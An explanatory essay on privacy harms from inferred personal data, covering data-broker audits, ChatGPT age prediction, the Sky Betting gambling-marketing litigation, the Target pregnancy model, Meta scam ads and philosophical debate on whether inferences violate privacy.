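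An earlier study, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), gave three general-purpose models 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. It compared the models' answers with people's answers to a short personality questionnaire from the same session. It concluded that the models had limited ability to infer personality, and urged caution about clinical uses.

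### Audits of data brokers

Companies were selling inferences of uncertain quality long before chatbots. In the best-known audit, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 ready-made audiences from 19 brokers. They checked age, gender and interest in sports, travel and fitness, according to *Researchers Lift the Curtain Behind the Black Box of Data Broker Records*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

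Even the brokers' gender labels were right only 42% of the time on average, ranging from 26% to 63%, according to a summary on a marketing blog, Nonagon's *How bad can digital targeting get*. In another test, the brokers identified the intended audience with an average accuracy of 24.4%, slightly worse than the 26.5% expected from picking people at random, according to notes on the study in *Frontier Papers*.

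Interests looked far more accurate, at 62% to 88%, but this may be due more to how common interests like travel and sport are than to the brokers' skill. If 70% of internet users are interested in travel, a broker that attached the label at random would be right 70% of the time.

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran five field tests with 15 data brokers to find out who gets the wrong labels. Brokers were more likely to have profiles of people who had higher incomes or lived in affluent areas, and those profiles were more likely to be accurate. Accuracy varied mainly with who the person was.

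People on low incomes are therefore more likely to be missing from brokers' files, which gives them some privacy, or to be described incorrectly in them. Both audits also predate the newest advertising models, which use unlabelled patterns that outsiders can't check in this way.

### Adults in teen mode

OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August, anyone the system estimates to be under 18 gets a separate version of the chatbot by default. This version limits violent and sexual content, refuses romantic role play, reminds users to take breaks and carries no advertising. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager therefore loses some features but also sees no ads.

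ChatGPT's age prediction system uses the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had their account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. It can override the date of birth a user gave. A teacher who spends every evening preparing homework questions could plausibly look like a pupil.

OpenAI has chosen to accept more errors of this kind by using the under-18 version when it isn't confident of someone's age (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). That is reasonable if sexual role play with a child is much worse than an adult having to prove their age. But the harm to adults depends on how many the system wrongly treats as minors, and neither page gives an error rate.

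The available figure is for minors mistaken for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times made this error for about 12% of minors. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million children. Suppose the system also mistook 5% of 900 million adults for minors, a rate invented for this example. Teen mode would then include 88 million minors and 45 million adults. About a third of the people in it would be adults, even at this low error rate, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

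Outside testers have found signs that the system also misses teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests over many days on accounts registered to adults. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The accounts may have been too new to give the system much behaviour to analyse, so the tests don't measure how many real teenagers it misses.

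Adults can appeal, but they have to supply more personal data. An outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, many of the adults the system misjudged soon after its launch objected more to having to supply this data than to the inconvenience.

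In January OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By November, OpenAI was warning on its help page that verification was not available for every account. Adults moved into teen mode by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, while others have to check whether their settings offer verification. Users can also write to OpenAI to object to age prediction itself.

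### A party label from the post office

Some false labels do obvious damage, as when the credit bureau TransUnion wrongly linked American consumers to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The harm is harder to define when a label offends someone but nobody acts on it.

In 2017, Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, began estimating the political affinities of the Austrian population so that it could sell addresses for targeted mailings. An algorithm used people's social and demographic characteristics to predict which party's advertising might interest them. One man, who had not consented, discovered that the company had given him a high affinity with a particular party. The label offended him, and he sued for €1,000, citing great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure, although the company had not passed the label on to anyone.

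A label such as "high affinity" for a political party can be reasonable for a group but wrong for most of its members. Suppose a party has 25% support nationally and 40% among men of a certain age in a certain district. A company might label all of those men "high affinity" because a mailing to them will reach many more supporters than a random one. Six in ten of them would support someone else or nobody.

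Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a person in this position must prove. In May 2023, in *UI v Österreichische Post* (Case C-300/21), the court ruled that people seeking compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, must show a breach, actual damage and a causal link between them, so a breach alone is not enough. It also ruled that national courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness. Austrian judges had rejected the man's claim partly because they thought mere annoyance fell below such a threshold.

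Under the ruling, people can claim compensation for even modest distress over an inferred label, but the right may be difficult to use. They have to know about the label and prove that it distressed them, and the award, which national courts set, may be smaller than the cost of going to court.

### Baby advertising after a stillbirth

An inference can also be right at first and become false. While pregnant in 2018, Gillian Brockell, a journalist at The Washington Post, used pregnancy hashtags on Instagram, clicked on advertisements for maternity clothes and set up a baby registry on Amazon. Her son was stillborn. In an open letter to technology companies that December, she described how the baby advertisements continued.

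Brockell pointed out that she had also left evidence of the loss, by searching for information about a baby that was not moving and announcing the stillbirth to friends online. After she told the platform that she didn't want to see an ad because it wasn't relevant, she began to see ads for nursing bras and pushchairs, as if she had given birth to a healthy child. Experian emailed her an invitation to finish registering her baby.

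Brockell couldn't see how the systems had chosen the ads. Her expected due date, rather than the option she clicked, may have triggered the ads for nursing bras. Both explanations rest on the assumption that a pregnancy leads to a baby. In the United States, fewer than 1 in 100 pregnancies that reach 20 weeks end in stillbirth, so a system that makes this assumption late in pregnancy will be right more than 99% of the time, but all of its errors will reach bereaved parents.

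Better accuracy would do little for bereaved parents, because an advertiser that is already right about 99% of its audience gains almost nothing by identifying the other 1%. The platform could instead stop the ads after a few signs of loss, and accept that some expectant parents would miss offers for pushchairs. Facebook's head of advertising apologised to Brockell and pointed to a setting that hid ads about parenting, but she would have had to know about it and find it in the days after her son's death.

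## Why is an inference a privacy harm, and does it matter whether it is true?

Companies hurt Gillian Brockell by acting on an inference after it had become false. It is harder to say what is wrong, if anything, with a true inference that nobody acts on. Suppose Maya uses a loyalty card at her supermarket. In March she stops buying wine and starts buying ginger tea and unscented soap. The supermarket's software compares her purchases with those of customers who joined its baby club, and correctly adds "pregnant" to her profile. The supermarket collected all these records lawfully. It tells nobody, charges her the usual prices and, unlike Target in the well-known story, sends her no advertising.

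Maya can't point to anything she has lost, yet many people would feel that the shop had no business knowing what it inferred about her. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the shop has wronged her. Much of the disagreement is about what she gave up when she handed over her card.

### Giving up what follows from the facts

The philosopher Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends what he calls the Inference Principle. Anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Applied to Maya, the argument has four premises:

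1. Maya chose to show the shop what she buys, so the shop obtained her purchase records legitimately.
2. The shop also learned legitimately, from other customers, which purchases tend to go with pregnancy.
3. Merely knowing or believing something about a person does not violate that person's rights.
4. If a process starts from legitimate information and every step is legitimate, so is the result.

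It follows that the shop has not violated her right to privacy. In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, about his own dialysis without knowing it means his kidneys have failed. It would be odd to accuse Tom of a violation for drawing the obvious conclusion. In another example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and learns from it that Jones probably votes Republican. Mainz thinks it makes no difference that a computer drew this conclusion. The fourth premise resembles Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point.

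The first premise is open to doubt. In a footnote, Mainz imagines that Tom asks about the dialysis because he knows what he can infer from it, and knows that Smith doesn't realise this and would object. Mainz accepts that Tom might then have obtained the information by deception, in which case the principle would not apply. A supermarket that runs a loyalty scheme to make predictions its customers don't foresee is in much the same position. Mainz also accepts that companies may have obtained much of their data illegitimately. The principle may therefore excuse far fewer commercial inferences than it seems to.

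Mainz only briefly answers a challenge from another philosopher, Lauritz Munch, who sees no relevant difference between learning a fact with an X-ray device and learning the same fact from statistics. Most people would object if the shop had put a scanner at its door that silently detected pregnancies, even if the shop told nobody. Mainz replies that the wrong in such cases lies in how someone obtained the original information. This reply will satisfy only those who already agree that the shop may use purchase records to infer pregnancies.

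### Keeping what you did not mean to reveal

In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) argue that people can waive any right only on purpose, so giving up privacy over one fact does not mean giving it up over everything that follows from it. Similarly, a driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car has not given the car away. Maya meant to reveal her groceries but not her pregnancy, so she keeps her right over the pregnancy, and the shop infringes it by working the pregnancy out.

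Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage donations to research. She doesn't realise that a specialist can use it to detect a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher finds the disorder and tells the newspapers, which most people would think wrongs her. More strangely, Rumbold and Wilson accept that, on their view, Sherlock Holmes would also infringe her right if he deduced the disorder from her conversation at a party, even if he told nobody.

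They limit the duty to information that the other party has reason to think the person wants to keep private. It doesn't apply when someone can't help drawing the conclusion, as when a friend's bad cooking shows that he didn't spend the summer training as a chef. An infringement can also be justified, for example if telling the family that a sister has lost her job would help them support her.

On this view, researchers may scan tweets for signs of flu, because people who tweet about their symptoms seldom mind others knowing. Scanning for suicidal thoughts is different. In 2014 the charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that did this and alerted users when people they followed on Twitter seemed to be in distress. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but after an angry response it withdrew the app for good within nine days of its launch.

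Mainz replies that the duty would be absurdly demanding. If Tim knew he couldn't help guessing Jones's politics from Jones's truck, he would have to cover his ears whenever Jones talked about the truck. Mainz also argues that people can waive a right unintentionally, because others judge consent by what a person's actions communicate. He adds that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what users share online.

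The first reply has little force against the shop, which had to gather data and train a model to identify Maya and could have chosen not to. The difficulty with the second is that people may know that companies make inferences without knowing which ones. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer from short pieces of text, and the participants did only a little better than chance. Maya can hardly communicate consent to an inference she has no way of foreseeing.

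### The norms of the setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity depends less on what Maya intended. It holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Those norms cover what type of information is shared, whom it describes, who sends and receives it, and on what terms. A woman tells her doctor in confidence that she is pregnant, so the doctor may not tell her employer. Sharing a fact in one setting does not make it available in every other, nor does it make available whatever someone could infer from it.

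The theory is harder to apply to Maya, because nobody told the shop she was pregnant. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, argue that this is a serious gap, because the theory covers flows of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, but not what a company infers from other data. One way to fill the gap is to apply the theory to the purchase records. Maya handed them over to pay for groceries and collect points, and the shop used them to estimate something about her health. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, reasons similarly about the Reddit comment that mentioned a hook turn. It is normal to share such a remark in a discussion, but people don't expect it to reveal personal details to anyone able to analyse it.

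This solution depends on what customers expect, and expectations change. If every supermarket predicted pregnancies for ten years, people might come to see it as normal. Gajavalli and colleagues criticise Nissenbaum's theory on these grounds, because established practices can cause new harms. The theory does allow people to criticise a norm if it defeats the purposes of the setting. If women avoided buying vitamins to escape the shop's predictions, for example, the practice would serve them badly, however normal it had become.

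### Can AI infer everything from everything?

If AI could infer any fact from any data, there would be little point in protecting medical records more strictly than grocery receipts. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) use "privacy nihilism" to mean abandoning categories of data for this reason. They argue that AI's ability to make such inferences is greatly exaggerated.

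Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that developers often take a complex concept, such as depression or political orientation, and fit it to whatever data they have, without first deciding what the concept means or which data are relevant. They call this conceptual overfitting, and compare it to a drunk looking for lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. One of their examples is predicting people's politics from whatever social media data are available, as the Facebook Likes study did. They contrast this with AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts protein structures. It learned from carefully described structures that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed to a shared database since 1971.

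The argument gives good reason to distrust a personality score, and it fits the weak results that researchers have had with personality. It gives much less reason to distrust the shop's prediction about Maya, because pregnancy is a clearly defined fact and the shop can check its predictions against due dates supplied by baby club members. Even a badly defined label can do harm if a company believes it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum recommend judging a use of data by its purpose and the people involved, not just by the type of data.

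In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues more radically that the law can't keep sensitive data separate from the ordinary data that reveal it, and should regulate according to use, harm and risk instead. Gajavalli and colleagues cite Solove's example of a religious leader who wants everyone to know about his role but doesn't want anyone to discriminate against him for it. A rule against discrimination would protect him without requiring him to keep his religion secret.

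### What changes if the shop uses the inference, or gets it wrong

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), Danielle Citron and Solove sort harms by their effects into physical, economic, reputational and psychological harms, discrimination, and harms to autonomy or relationships. Maya's original case barely fits any of these categories. The closest is harm to autonomy, which includes losing control over one's data. A regulator concerned with risk could still object, because hackers might steal the score or a new manager might find a use for it.

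If the shop tells Maya's employer, she may lose a promotion, and her colleagues may hear the news before her family does. Almost everyone in this debate could call that a wrong. Mainz could too, because his principle covers only making the inference.

Now suppose the shop tells nobody but withdraws Maya's discounts on prams because it expects her to buy one anyway. This harms her economically, but Mainz could call the pricing unfair and still deny that the shop had violated her privacy. The distinction matters because a rule against unfair pricing would let the shop keep the score as long as it charged everyone the same, while a privacy rule might require it to delete the score or never calculate it.

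If Maya isn't pregnant, Rumbold and Wilson's argument is harder to apply, because there is no hidden fact for the shop to discover. Mainz sets false inferences aside, though he finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates their privacy. Citron and Solove's categories apply whether or not the inference is true, since Maya can lose a promotion over a false label as easily as over a true one. To correct a false label, she may also have to tell the shop about her health.

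Whether an inference is true therefore affects what kind of wrong the shop commits, but it is a poor test of which inferences the shop may draw. The shop can't tell which of its labels are false, so it couldn't follow a rule that protected only people it labels correctly or only people it labels incorrectly. Some legal scholars have proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which would instead require a company to justify its data and methods.

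### Whose data make the prediction possible?

Like the site that estimated its visitors' debts, the shop relied on other people's data, in this case data from the women in its baby club. This use of other people's data is central to the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's *Predictive privacy* (2021). He says a system violates a person's predictive privacy when it uses data about many other people to predict sensitive information about that person, without their knowledge or against their will. He calls the step from a statistic about a group to a claim about one person the "prediction gap". The women in the baby club may have agreed to the use of their own data, but they could not agree on Maya's behalf. Mühlhoff concludes that data protection is a collective matter, which individual consent cannot settle.

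Mainz considers a version of this objection in which Facebook uses the politics of someone's friends to infer the politics of that person, who has no account. He answers that people make such guesses about one another all the time, and that a company making very many of them is no different in principle. It can still be very different in practice, because a company that infers that Maya is pregnant may also set the price of prams, which a neighbour who guesses the same thing doesn't do.

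Computer scientists who work on differential privacy have a different reason for denying that the baby club's data breach Maya's privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for people whose records go into an analysis. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. An analysis M gives the guarantee, at a level set by the number ε, if for every set of possible results S:

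P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a result that has a 20% chance of occurring without a woman's record has at most a 22.1% chance with it. Analysts achieve this limit by adding random noise, so nobody can tell much from the result about whether she took part or what her record contained.

Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) explains what differential privacy does not protect against. Suppose a smoker takes part in a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer, and his insurer, which knows he smokes, raises his premium. The study has cost him money, but it would have reached the same conclusion without him, so on this view it did not breach his privacy. Otherwise, every useful medical finding would breach the privacy of everyone it applied to, including people who were not in the study.

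This is a convincing account of what people risk by contributing data. Learning which purchases go with pregnancy is like the smoking study. But Mühlhoff is asking about the next step, when the shop applies the pattern to Maya's own purchases, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. Gajavalli and colleagues make the same point about hiring software. Training it with differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but the software may still uncover secrets about the job candidates it assesses.

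The formula also shows why individual consent is so weak here. One woman's record hardly changes the result. This protects her as a contributor, but it also means the shop could identify Maya almost as well if any one member left the baby club.

### What people object to

Two studies have asked people about inferences directly. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* drew inferences from the exported chat histories of 18 regular ChatGPT users, adapting a method that Shaikh and colleagues had used on screenshots and emails. Each participant chose one inference from each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. From the remaining inferences in each category, the software added the one it estimated to be most sensitive. Participants rated 215 inferences on scales from 1 to 5.

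Their average comfort was about 4, and on the whole they felt more curious than upset. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Surprise had a large effect:

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

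This gives some support to Rumbold and Wilson, since people can't intend to reveal something if they would be surprised that a system had inferred it. One woman who read that she might be socially isolated didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected the system to infer it from her chats.

Participants were uncomfortable with about 65% of the inferences they considered inaccurate (22 of roughly 34), compared with 9% of those they considered accurate (15 of 166). But a correct inference could be just as unwelcome, and the 15 included some about gender identity and unpublished research. Participants tended to want false inferences corrected or removed, and to want limits on who could use the true ones.

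Participants also cared about who would use an inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Contextual integrity would predict this drop, but each question changed both the recipient and the purpose, so we can't tell which mattered more. One participant reasoned more like Mainz, saying they had in effect consented to the intrusion by choosing to use ChatGPT for help with emails.

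The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and people who dislike such inferences may be less likely to volunteer. The participants also judged inferences made by the researchers' software, which may differ from ChatGPT's.

Gajavalli and colleagues surveyed 400 college and university students about decisions that used inferred information. Each student saw one scenario, about either software that predicts who will drop out of a course or software that recommends job candidates. Students then rated 14 possible harms, including bias, manipulation, stress and invasion of privacy, for each of six kinds of information: demographics, personality, emotional state, motivation, creativity and disability. Ratings ran from −2 (strongly disagree that the harm would result) to 2 (strongly agree).

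Students expected almost all of the harms when software used demographics, emotional states or disability. They worried about software using motivation or creativity to predict dropouts, but not to choose job candidates. They often expected harm from information they did not consider private. For example, when the dropout software used demographics, women rated stereotyping 1.26 on average and invasion of privacy 0.55, while men rated them 0.87 and 0.15.

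Students who expected one harm tended to expect the others, and a single factor accounted for 50% to 66% of the variation in their answers. Gajavalli and colleagues conclude that all 14 ratings measure privacy harm. But a general distrust of AI decisions could produce the same pattern, because several of the harms they rated, such as inaccurate or inconsistent decisions, would be problems even if the software used no personal secrets.

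The researchers think the results support defining privacy as protection against harm. But Mainz could cite the same answers for his view, because many students objected to stereotyping and bias without regarding the information as private. Both scenarios also ended in a decision about someone's education or job, so we can't tell from the survey whether students would object to a shop that knew about Maya's pregnancy but didn't act on it.

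## When have inferred secrets and weaknesses been used against people?

Maya's imaginary supermarket did nothing with its inference. Critics accuse real companies of using their inferences to sell to vulnerable people or charge them more, and the evidence varies greatly in strength. Court findings are the strongest evidence because the accused company had a chance to contest the claims, although a higher court may still overturn the findings. When a company settles with a regulator, nobody tests the allegations at trial. A leaked document shows what employees wrote, which may differ from what the company did, and an anecdote is weak evidence of how often something happens.

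### The Target story

The best-known case is an anecdote from *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a New York Times Magazine article by Charles Duhigg (2012). Duhigg reported that a man complained at a Target shop near Minneapolis that the company was sending his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for baby clothes and cots. The manager apologised, and rang a few days later to apologise again. The father said he had since spoken to his daughter, and that she was pregnant and due in August.

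Duhigg attributed the story to an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. The evidence that Target had a pregnancy model is much better, because Andrew Pole, the statistician who built it, described it to Duhigg. Pole studied how women on Target's baby registry changed their shopping as their due dates approached. Many bought supplements such as calcium and zinc early in pregnancy, and large amounts of unscented lotion a little later. The model used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but declined to address them one by one.

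Duhigg's article doesn't establish how accurate the score was, or that it triggered the coupons the father saw. A shop that knew nothing about its customers could produce the same story. Suppose it mailed baby coupons to a million randomly chosen women, and one in a thousand was pregnant without her family knowing. The coupons would reach 1,000 such women, and a single surprised father would be enough to make the shop seem able to detect pregnancies.

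A Target executive told the journalist Charles Duhigg that some women reacted badly to obvious baby mailings, so the company began printing baby offers beside ones for unrelated products, such as lawnmowers. A customer therefore can't tell from ordinary-looking coupons whether Target has estimated her chance of being pregnant.

### How Sky Betting marketed to a gambler

A British lawsuit produced much more detailed evidence. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, activated an account with the online bookmaker Sky Betting and Gaming in April 2017. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), he received no direct marketing at first. The company recorded a change in his preferences on 26 July and began marketing to him two days later. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports his claim that he received an average of two marketing emails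 a day. The Guardian reported a consistent total of more than 1,300 over two years.

Sky Betting held around 500 continuously updated data points on each customer, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. It used them in "propensity models", which estimate how likely a customer is to do something. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, which draws partly on statements by RTM's lawyers, describes several of these models. One predicted whether customers who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, so that marketing staff could find those likely to respond to encouragement. Another flagged customers with abnormally high activity on a particular game, so that the company could improve its offers to them.

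The models rated RTM as a "high value" customer. According to the trial judgment quoted in Bailiwick Express' *Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler*, Sky Betting selected him for 114 email campaigns in August 2018 alone, nearly four a day. By then he had run out of money and was paying off loans. The company had a system for suppressing marketing to high-risk customers, but never classed him as high-risk. The trial judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, found that the financial triggers were set too high for a man of his means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

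These findings don't establish that Sky Betting inferred an addiction and then chose to exploit it. The company used models to find people who would gamble more and respond to offers, and a compulsive gambler may do both. Its own witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk of harm. A pattern can affect how a company treats someone even if nobody has labelled it, as with the political direction in X's recommender.

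The company could have looked for signs of addiction in the same data. In August 2017, a month after the emails to RTM began, the charity GambleAware published research in which PwC (2017) reported that online operators could use 22 markers to accurately detect problem gamblers from data they already held. This method would still flag some people who had no problem, but wrongly withholding a betting offer does much less harm than wrongly refusing a loan.

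### Why the High Court found for him

RTM sued for his losses and distress, and Sky Betting replied that he had consented. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the same standard applied to the cookies and marketing emails in the case.

In January 2025 Collins Rice ruled for RTM. She considered what he had understood and wanted, whether he had made an autonomous choice about consent, and how well the company could prove each of these. She accepted that someone can freely choose to tick a box without reading the terms. But she found that RTM had clicked through the notices with little or no thought because he wanted to get on with gambling, and that his consent came from the same compulsion as his betting.

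She also found that consent forms introduced in 2018 gave Sky Betting a reasonably sound basis for assuming that most customers had made a real choice. In her view this was not enough, because the company had to prove consent for the particular customer who challenged it. She described her conclusion as possibly "a fine balance".

The judge wrote that the company's profiling was "parasitic on the obtaining of the data" and on the marketing, meaning that it had no other purpose and so no separate legal basis. This was a narrower legal point than several news reports suggested when they said she had called the company's profiling practices "parasitic".

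### Why the Court of Appeal reversed

In April 2026 three appeal judges unanimously set aside the ruling. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, held that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box. A company must prove that the act signified agreement and met the four conditions in the GDPR. The customer's state of mind is irrelevant because the test is objective. A court looks at what the company told its customers, what choices it offered them and its general relationship with them.

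Warby's main practical argument was that no company could be sure of complying with the High Court's test, because even one with perfect forms might have a customer with an addiction it couldn't know about. The same problem would affect sellers of alcohol, or any business whose customer had ticked a box because a blackmailer told him to. The Court of Appeal also found the trial unfair to Sky Betting. RTM had argued that he never opted in to marketing, so the company had too little opportunity to answer the judge's theory that his addiction had undermined his consent.

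Sky Betting had proposed a less strict rule, with support from the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. Under this rule, consent might be invalid if the company knew or should have known that the customer was addicted. Warby rejected this too, because courts would have to investigate both the customer's ability to choose and the company's knowledge, and the company might have to prove that it had not known. An operator's knowledge is therefore irrelevant to whether a customer has consented, even if its software has flagged the customer as an addict.

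Warby suggested that other rules could protect such a customer. The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly, and he said it might be unfair to use someone's data when the company knew or should have known that a condition had compromised their ability to choose. A court could consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's codes. If a customer told the company about his condition, ticking a box might also no longer count as "unambiguous" consent. As the law firm Lewis Silkin points out, these remarks on fairness were not part of the ruling, so they don't bind later courts.

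The words "should have known" matter because, if only actual knowledge counted, a bookmaker could model who will spend more and protect itself by never checking who is being harmed.

| Trial judge's finding | Result of the appeal |
|---|---|
| RTM's addiction made his consent invalid | Overturned |
| The evidence did not settle whether he had actively opted in to marketing in July 2017 | Overturned: he most likely ticked a box |
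| Sky Betting used cookies to personalise its direct marketing to him | Overturned: there was no evidence for this |
| Profiling him for marketing was therefore unlawful | Overturned |
| The models rated him "high value" and never as high enough risk to stop marketing | Not overturned |

Collins Rice made no finding that Sky Betting had grounds to know RTM was a problem gambler. Such a finding would have mattered because the company had conceded that, if it had such grounds, it could not rely on its own "legitimate interests" to justify marketing to him.

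### What remains to be decided

RTM still has claims that Sky Betting processed his data unfairly and collected more than it needed. He also argues that the data revealed a gambling addiction and so counted as special category data. No court has decided how much, if anything, the marketing added to his losses, because Collins Rice left compensation for a later hearing.

After the April judgment, the appeal judges themselves decided that RTM had validly consented to direct marketing and sent his remaining claims to a different High Court judge, according to Lopez (2026), in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*. Lopez is a partner at the firm that represented Sky Betting. In September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on some of his grounds, according to its page on *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The page lists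 whether consent has a subjective element among the issues, but does not specify which grounds the court allowed.

A fairness claim could depend on what Sky Betting should have known, which a recent negligence case suggests may be hard to prove. According to *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026), a November 2026 ruling over the suicide of another gambler, Luke Ashton, narrowed the circumstances in which a court will find that an operator knew of a customer's disorder. Negligence and data protection are separate areas of law, so the ruling doesn't decide RTM's claim.

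### Mobilewalla's audiences

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the American data broker Mobilewalla of using phone location data to build audiences for advertisers, including one of pregnant women. The evidence against the company consists of these allegations.

Much of the data came from advertising auctions. When an app has space for an ad, it can send potential bidders the phone's identifier and location. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept this information even when it lost the auction. According to the complaint, the company collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020. The FTC also said the company had used phone data to analyse the racial backgrounds of people protesting over the killing of George Floyd.

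Location is only indirect evidence of pregnancy. A phone that is at a maternity clinic for an hour every month may belong to a patient, but one that is there every day more likely belongs to a midwife. The FTC did not need to show that the labels were accurate, because its case concerned how Mobilewalla collected and sold sensitive data.

Mobilewalla settled without admitting the allegations, and in January 2025 the FTC finalised an order restricting the company's use and sale of sensitive location data. The complaint is good evidence that a regulator found reason to act after an investigation, but no court tested the allegations. It is also unclear what buyers did with the audience of pregnant women. Some may have used it to sell prams, while others may have used it for purposes the women would have found much more threatening.

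### Facebook and distressed teenagers

In May 2017, The Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document that two of the company's Australian executives had prepared for a bank. The document described how Facebook could monitor posts and photos to tell when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure". It covered 6.4 million young people in Australia and New Zealand, some of them still at school.

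Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said a researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people expressed themselves, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target ads. It also admitted that the work had not followed its research review process.

These statements can be consistent with the document. A company can know that teenagers tend to feel worse on Sunday evenings without knowing how any one teenager feels. An advertiser could still use that pattern by running an ad on Sunday evenings, which would reach distressed teenagers, along with many others, without scoring anyone individually.

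In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company could identify when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless and shared this information with advertisers. She said that if a girl deleted a selfie, for example, that might be a good time to show her a beauty ad, because she might be feeling bad about her appearance. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

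Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook at the time and testified to senators under oath, so her account deserves more weight than an anonymous story. But she had fallen out with the company and published a critical memoir. The leaked document is strong evidence that Facebook staff studied young people's emotions and presented the results to a potential advertiser. The claim that Facebook used individual teenagers' distress to target them with ads depends mainly on her testimony, which Meta disputes. Neither source measures whether such ads worked, but later experiments provide more evidence on that question.

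### More scams for people who click on scams

*Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (Reuters, 2025) draws on internal Meta documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In another document, it estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher rates, intending to deter them.

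The documents also noted that people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system personalises ads according to users' interests. As with the lender's ad that reached a woman in debt, the predicted chance of a click helps decide which ad wins the auction. A click on one scam ad raises that chance for similar ads, which makes them more likely to win.

Meta's ad system can show more scam ads to people who have fallen for one, even if nobody at Meta decides to look for gullible people. People who lose money to a scam ad usually have to click on it first, and that click makes the system more likely to show them similar ads. The system doesn't necessarily identify victims, since people may also click out of curiosity or suspicion.

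A Meta spokesman said the documents presented "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Meta did not deny that the documents were its own, so they are stronger evidence of how its system works than an outsider's guess. They don't show how many extra scam ads a typical user saw after clicking on one, or how much money those extra ads cost people.

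### Do companies charge people what they would pay?

Surveillance pricing means using someone's personal data to set the price they are charged. To do this well, a company has to estimate the person's willingness to pay, which is the highest price they would accept. There is good evidence that companies can make this estimate, but much less evidence that ordinary shops use it to set prices.

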